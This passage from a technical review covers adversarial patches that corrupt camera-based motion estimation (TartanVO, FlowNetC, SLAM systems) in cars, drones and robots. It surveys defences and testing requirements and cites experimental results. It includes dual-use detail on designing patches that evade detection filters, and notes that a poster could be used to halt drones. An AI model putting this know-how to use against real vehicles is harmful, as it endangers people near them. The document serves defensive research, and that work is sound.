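A self-driving car has the least room for error. Shen and colleagues calculate that a drift of 0.9 metres is enough to take a car off a local road, and 1.9 metres off a highway. They also warn that obstacle detection may not help, because in such designs only the positioning system checks whether the car is on the road. However, a car with a lidar map barely uses the kind of estimate that a patch corrupts. A car that depended mainly on cameras and visual odometry would be more vulnerable.

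For a drone at 100 metres, the surface would have to be the size of a large roof or a sports field. The drone also has few obstacles near it and can tolerate being 30 metres off for a while. The worst case is probably a long flight over water or desert, where a small heading error grows and the map has no features to match. But a giant printed pattern would be conspicuous there.

An indoor robot meets the first three premises most easily. It has no satellite signal, it moves slowly, and an ordinary poster fills much of its view. It also has the best chance of correcting the error, because it revisits places and can close loops. If it goes wrong, it will usually bump into a shelf or stop in the wrong aisle, though a heavy forklift could hurt someone.

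A drone flying between buildings is the most worrying case. Its satellite signal is weak where it most needs accurate positioning, large flat walls surround it, and an error of a few metres can end in a collision. Nemcovsky and colleagues simulated this setting, but their simulated drone had no inertial sensors, and whether a patch could bring down such a drone depends mainly on those sensors.

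## Defences and how to test them

The inertial sensors a drone carries for navigation may also be its best protection against an adversarial patch, though they help only after the network has produced a wrong motion estimate. Other defences act earlier, by removing suspicious patterns from the image, building a network that is less sensitive to them, or comparing the motion seen in different parts of the scene. Most measurements of these defences come from image classifiers, optical flow networks and classical SLAM, so estimates of how well the defences would protect a system like TartanVO are partly guesswork.

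### Removing the patch from the image

Adversarial patches often have sharper texture than the wall around them. Two filters, Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) and Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP), use this difference to find them. Both divide the image into small overlapping blocks, measure how abruptly the brightness changes within each, and mark the blocks that stand out. LGS then darkens the marked pixels, often to black, while ILP fills them in with colours from their surroundings.

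Informed attackers had already defeated LGS on classifiers by the time Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) published *Detection Defenses*. They tested both filters on seven optical flow networks, using ordinary patches and patches designed to get past each filter. Designing the second kind requires a gradient through the filter, but a step such as marking or not marking a block has no useful gradient. Scheurer and colleagues replaced such steps with smooth approximations when computing the gradient, and they penalised sharp texture in the patch so that the filter would not detect it.

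The table gives their results for LGS on five of the networks, in pixels. The last three columns show how much a patch changed the flow outside its own area.

| Network | Error on clean images, without → with filter | Patch, no filter | Ordinary patch, filter on | Patch made for the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.4 → 16.7 | 73.7 | 3.8 | 23.4 |
| FlowNetC, redesigned | 11.1 → 13.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
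| PWC-Net | 13.3 → 14.6 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| RAFT | 0.63 → 1.42 | 0.33 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| FlowFormer | 0.62 → 1.42 | 0.57 | 1.30 | 1.67 |

The filter helped FlowNetC a lot until the attacker took it into account. On all the other networks, it made the flow less accurate on clean images and more sensitive to patches, even ordinary ones. ILP did about as badly.

Scheurer and colleagues trace the problem to the filter, which removes useful detail all over a clean image. Because it selects blocks by comparing them with the rest of the image, it acts on a very sharp patch and leaves other areas alone. The flow in those areas then changes, often for the better. A plain checkerboard changed the flow of filtered RAFT by 1.45 pixels, as much as the optimised patches did, but that of unfiltered RAFT by only 0.19. Some of the apparent vulnerability therefore comes from the measure, which counts any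 change as harm. The loss of accuracy on clean images is the firmer result, as filtering more than doubled the error of the best networks.

Based on the 2022 patch experiments by Nemcovsky and colleagues, a perfect blackening filter could at best cut TartanVO's average error on new flights from 6.1 metres to about 2.6. The lower figure comes from their clean baseline, which had a black square where the patch would go, just as such a filter would leave. A real filter would also black out windows and other useful texture, and might mark different areas from one frame to the next.

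In their study of roadside posters, Chen and colleagues developed a detector for classical SLAM. It first compares each pixel's brightness x with that of its neighbours xᵢ:

texture = arctan( Σ (xᵢ − x) / x )

Dividing by x makes texture in shadow count as much as texture in sunlight. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress normal textures and restore them, then processes the result. It restores unfamiliar textures poorly, and a large restoration error triggers an alarm. Only then does the SLAM system change how it weights its matches. In the formula that Chen and colleagues use, a match with squared error E has the weight

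w = 1 / (1 + (μ/r)²·E)

where μ is a constant and r is the reliability of the point. The aim is to give less weight to points in dense texture. (The paper describes r as increasing with density, which would do the opposite, so this is presumably a slip.)

The detector caught 36 of 38 attacks and raised no false alarm in 62 clean scenarios. With only 62 scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%. The reweighting prevented every loss of tracking, but its effect on accuracy varied. In a library, it cut DynaSLAM's error from 6.27 to 2.59 metres, close to the 2.34 metres without an attack. In a corridor, it cut the error from 5.77 to 3.95 metres, still twice the 1.98 metres without an attack. SVO Pro, another classical system, hardly benefited in either place.

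Chen and colleagues describe the detector as lightweight and concede that an attacker could design patches that look more like ordinary texture. Such patches may be weaker, so the detector may limit the damage even when an attacker evades it. On FlowNetC without any filter, patches made to evade LGS changed the flow by 50 pixels, compared with 74 for unrestricted patches.

*Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* describes a simpler defence against false loop closures, which is to give robots a database of known attack images. The database can protect only against patterns already recorded.

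### Making the network harder to mislead

Adversarial training includes attacks in the training itself. In each round, the software computes a patch P that raises the network's error L, then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce that error:

min over θ of the average of [ max over P of L(θ, P) ]

Adversarial training needs much more computing than ordinary training because it has to search for each patch. If each search takes 20 gradient steps, training needs roughly 20 times as much computing. Scheurer and colleagues list adversarial training among the methods that have made classifiers more robust to patches. TartanVO's original training included no deliberately corrupted flow, so there is room to try it. However, a network trained this way may resist only patterns like those in its training, and an attacker can search for longer or try another kind of pattern.

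Redesigning a network can work very well when its fault is known. The redesigned FlowNetC in the table, Schrodi and colleagues' version with the wider matching window, cut the effect of a patch by 97% and reduced the error on clean images from 15.4 to 11.1 pixels. None of the filters came close to this. But the redesign fixed a fault specific to FlowNetC, and nobody has established which part of TartanVO causes its weakness.

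A more general approach is to limit any one region's influence on the result. Suppose the software cuts each image into nine regions, estimates the camera's turn from each one separately, and takes the median. If a patch touches at most four regions, the other five estimates are unaffected, and the median lies between the lowest and highest of those five, whatever the patch looks like. The software has to cut up the image before the network processes it, or the patch could affect the estimates for other regions whose receptive fields include it.

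Some defences for image classifiers come with a certified bound, a guaranteed limit on an attack's effect, but Scheurer and colleagues note that these defences often improve robustness less than other methods.

A large patch makes the nine-region scheme useless for visual odometry. In TartanVO's 640 by 448 image, the 2022 patch would be a square about 250 pixels wide. Placed in the centre, it covers only 22% of the image but touches all nine regions, so the guarantee no longer holds. With 56 regions, it touches at most 25, fewer than half. But each region is only 80 by 64 pixels. It may contain only sky, and in such a narrow view, a small turn looks much like a sideways movement.

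Even a tight bound on the error at each step can allow serious drift. In the earlier example, a constant false rotation of 0.1° per frame put the estimate 10 metres off after 45 metres of flight, and a guarantee of at most 0.1° per frame would still permit that error.

MAC-VO, a visual odometry system with two cameras, uses a network's predicted uncertainty to choose which points to track and how much weight to give each one. This helps with blur and blank surfaces, but an attacker who knows the network could target the predicted uncertainty, just as they could target the confidence weights in DROID-SLAM and DPVO.

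### Comparing motion across the scene

All the static objects in a scene should imply the same camera motion, so software can estimate the motion from different regions or cameras and check whether the estimates agree.

Outlier rejection works well for moving objects, but a static patch has the same apparent motion as the wall it is on. The patch becomes an outlier only when the network's estimate of its motion is wrong by a detectable amount.

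The standard geometric check for a match between two images is the epipolar constraint:

x₂ᵀ [t]ₓ R x₁ = 0

Here x₁ and x₂ are the lines of sight to the same point from the two camera positions, and R and t are the rotation and translation between those positions. The matrix [t]ₓ takes the cross product with t. The equation requires the two lines of sight and the line between the camera positions to lie in one plane.

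But the constraint gives only one equation for the two components of flow, so it cannot detect an error along the direction it leaves free. Such an error looks like a different distance to the wall. When the 2022 simulated drone flies sideways 50 metres from the wall, a point on the wall shifts by about 1.3 pixels per frame. If the network estimates this shift as 1.0 pixel, the wall appears to be about 64 metres away, and the match still passes. A second camera could measure the distance independently and expose this error, but at 50 metres it would have to be mounted well apart from the first to be accurate.

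Small errors are also hard to separate from noise. A false turn of 0.1° corresponds to a shift of about 0.7 pixels, less than the tolerance of a pixel or so in a typical RANSAC vote. Comparing images further apart in time would help. Over ten frames, the false turns add up to 1°, or almost 7 pixels, so a direct match between the first and eleventh frames should differ from the sum of the steps. The patch could still go undetected if it caused the same total error in the direct match.

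*Edge-Enabled VIO with Long-Tracked Features for High-Accuracy Low-Altitude IoT Navigation* (2025) describes how ORB-SLAM3 reduces the weight of matches with large errors and drops the worst ones. With the usual Huber loss, a match whose error e exceeds a limit k gets a weight of k/|e|, so an error four times the limit gets a quarter of the normal weight. The paper warns that this can skew the calculation when the tracked points have drifted. A patch could cause a similar problem. The software measures errors from its current estimate, so if that estimate already follows the patch, the correct matches lose weight.

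A camera facing another way is a stronger check because it may not see the patch at all. If X is the fixed transformation between two cameras on a rigid frame, their motions are related by

T_B = X⁻¹ T_A X

Two cameras fixed rigidly to the same vehicle must turn by the same angle, however they are mounted, so comparing their rotation estimates can reveal an attack. This requires an extra camera, the computing power to run it, and a third source to determine which estimate is wrong when the two disagree. An attacker would need patterns in both views, or a patch whose effect stays below the alarm threshold. None of the patch studies described so far tested such a comparison.

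### Checking the camera against other sensors

Inertial sensors can expose a large, sudden error in visual odometry, but slow drift is harder to catch. *Detection and Recovery of Adversarial Slow-Pose Drift in Offloaded Visual-Inertial Odometry* (Saha, Absur and Debroy, 2025) tests a defence against slow drift on simulated virtual-reality headsets. To save power, the headset sends its camera images and inertial readings to a server, which returns the estimated pose. The attacker controls the server and adds small errors to some of the poses.

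Between replies, the headset tracks its own motion with its inertial sensors. An autoencoder trained on 100 clean runs checks whether each new pose fits that motion. If a pose doesn't fit, the headset drops it and carries on with the inertial estimate. Because that estimate drifts, the headset accepts a pose anyway after 12 strong alarms in a row.

| Share of poses falsified | Position error, no defence | Position error, defended | Rotation error, no defence | Rotation error, defended |
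|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07 cm | 0.40 cm | 0.01° | 0.05° |
| 25% | 10.3 cm | 0.39 cm | 16.4° | 0.05° |
| 50% | 13.0 cm | 1.4 cm | 33.9° | 2.2° |
| 75% | 14.3 cm | 27.8 cm | 49.5° | 23.2° |

The defence worked very well when the attacker falsified up to half the poses, and took only about 5 milliseconds per pose. When 75% were falsified, the defence almost doubled the position error, because the headset repeatedly had to accept false poses. The detector also flagged more poses than the attacker had changed. With 25% falsified, it classed only 44% of poses as normal, although 75% were unaltered. Saha and colleagues explain that one false pose also corrupts the motion estimate used to check the next.

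These figures are for the best of ten runs in each condition, so typical results were presumably worse. The attacker also chose poses at random and did not try to stay below the detector's threshold. A patch gives an attacker much less control than a compromised server does, but designers of a patch detector would face the same dilemma over how long to distrust the camera.

An attacker may target the inertial sensors too. *VIMU* describes a defence for drones that predicts their motion from a physical model of aerodynamics and propeller thrust, and uses those predictions to detect and recover from such attacks. The same kind of prediction could in principle also be used to check the camera. However, more sensors do not guarantee safety. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of combined sensing among the field's overlooked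 problems.

A ground robot can also compare the camera with its wheels. If its left and right wheels are a distance b apart and roll distances d_L and d_R, the robot has turned by

Δθ = (d_R − d_L) / b

in radians. With wheels half a metre apart, a real turn of 5° requires a difference of 4.4 centimetres between them. If the camera reports such a turn and the wheels rolled equally far, one of them is wrong. This check is cheap, and a poster can't influence it, but wheel slip causes false alarms and a slow false turn can pass as slip.

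Matching the camera view to a map limits drift, whatever its cause. *FoundLoc* (2023) combines a drone's visual-inertial odometry with map alignment and place recognition in a Kalman filter. It uses only the most recent key images for the alignment, which limits the effect of older drift. This approach needs a stored map and recognisable ground. Place recognition also relies on the camera and usually on a neural network, so an attacker might target it too.

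*Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* examines how good an attack detector for visual place recognition would have to be. Its experiments use simulated detectors with chosen error rates instead of a real one. A robot follows a recorded route at one of two speeds. In each zone, 10% of its images are attacked at the safe speed and 70% at the other. The robot ignores position estimates that the detector flags. After enough alarms, it tries both speeds and keeps the one that produces fewer alarms.

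A detector that caught 75% of attacks and wrongly flagged 25% of clean images roughly halved the average error. With a recognition network called SALAD, the average error fell from 0.60 to 0.25 metres in an office and from 0.65 to 0.38 metres on a campus. The largest errors, about 35 and 81 metres, did not change, because some attacks still got through. A detector no better than chance gave no benefit.

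The error rates look acceptable because the simulated robot was attacked so often. If only one image in 1,000 were attacked, more than 99% of the same detector's alarms would be false, and a camera taking 30 images per second would trigger seven or eight false alarms every second. A usable detector would have to raise far fewer false alarms or combine evidence from many images.

Once the software flags the camera as unreliable, the drone may do best to stop. *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026) compares ways for a drone to recover after losing its view. On inertial sensors alone, the position drifted by about 8 centimetres in four seconds and 25 to 30 centimetres in seven. The accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared used in earlier examples would produce almost exactly this drift. If the drone held its position or backed up to a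 surface it had already seen, only 2–8% of the error remained once the images returned. Flying on over unfamiliar ground was riskier, and when tracking resumed badly on the far side, the drone completed its task in only 6 of 30 cases.

Those tests used outages, which are easy to recognise. A patch leaves the camera with a sharp image, so the software must first detect that something is wrong. A drone that stops in front of the patch will also still have it in view. Stopping can even serve the attacker's purpose, since a poster that makes every drone stop could be used to keep drones out of a street.

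### What a sound test needs

The next table lists what a convincing test of a patch, or a defence against one, should include. The last column compares these requirements with the tests by Nemcovsky and colleagues.

| Requirement | Reason | Tests of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline with the bare scene | a black square can itself raise the error | black square only |
| Random, shuffled and ordinary patterns, coarse enough for the camera to resolve | any bold pattern might do harm | random and finely shuffled patterns, but not in closed loop |
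| New places as well as new positions | the patch may work on only one wall | new positions only |
| Several networks | TartanVO may be unusually weak | TartanVO only |
| Coverage and time in view | the result may depend on an unrealistic surface | both reported |
| A printed patch | blur, glare and ink may weaken the pattern | pattern inserted by software |
| Closed loop with all the vehicle's sensors | other sensors may correct or reject the error | closed loop with a camera only |
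| An attacker who knows the defence | a defence may stop only the patches it was tuned on | no defence tested |

Scheurer and colleagues also advise researchers testing a defence to measure accuracy on clean images again with the defence switched on, and to test the protected component separately. For TartanVO, that means reporting the optical flow as well as the final path. Otherwise it is unclear whether a filter improved the flow or the pose network was insensitive to the damage.

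Tests also need enough flights to detect small effects. If the difference between matched flights with and without a patch had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 50 matched pairs, rather than ten flights, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the 2022 closed-loop test.

The SLAM Adversarial Lab, software that Hefny and colleagues built to test SLAM in bad conditions, could do some of this work. It runs different systems on the same altered recordings and compares each system's results with its own results on the unaltered recordings. The seven systems in its published tests include DROID-SLAM, MASt3R-SLAM and VGGT-SLAM. It has eight built-in disturbances: rain, fog, night, a dirty lens, a cracked lens, motion blur, video compression and dropped frames.

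None of these is an optimised patch, but users can add their own modules. A module receives each image with its depth map and frame number, and returns an altered image. A patch module would also have to calculate where the chosen surface appears in every frame. Because the software works on recordings, it can't test a printed patch or a vehicle that steers by its own estimate.

The software's search for a failure point may be its most useful feature for patch research. The user sets a maximum acceptable error, and the software repeatedly halves the range of severities until it finds where the system first exceeds that error. For ORB-SLAM3 in fog at night, this took eight runs instead of 37. Hefny and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could slow down or stop when it reaches such a boundary. With a patch module, the software could search for the smallest coverage that causes a given error.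 Halving the range is reliable only if the error rises steadily with severity, however, and GCN-SLAM sometimes lost track under weak image changes but not under stronger ones. A patch test should therefore also sample coverages well below the boundary.
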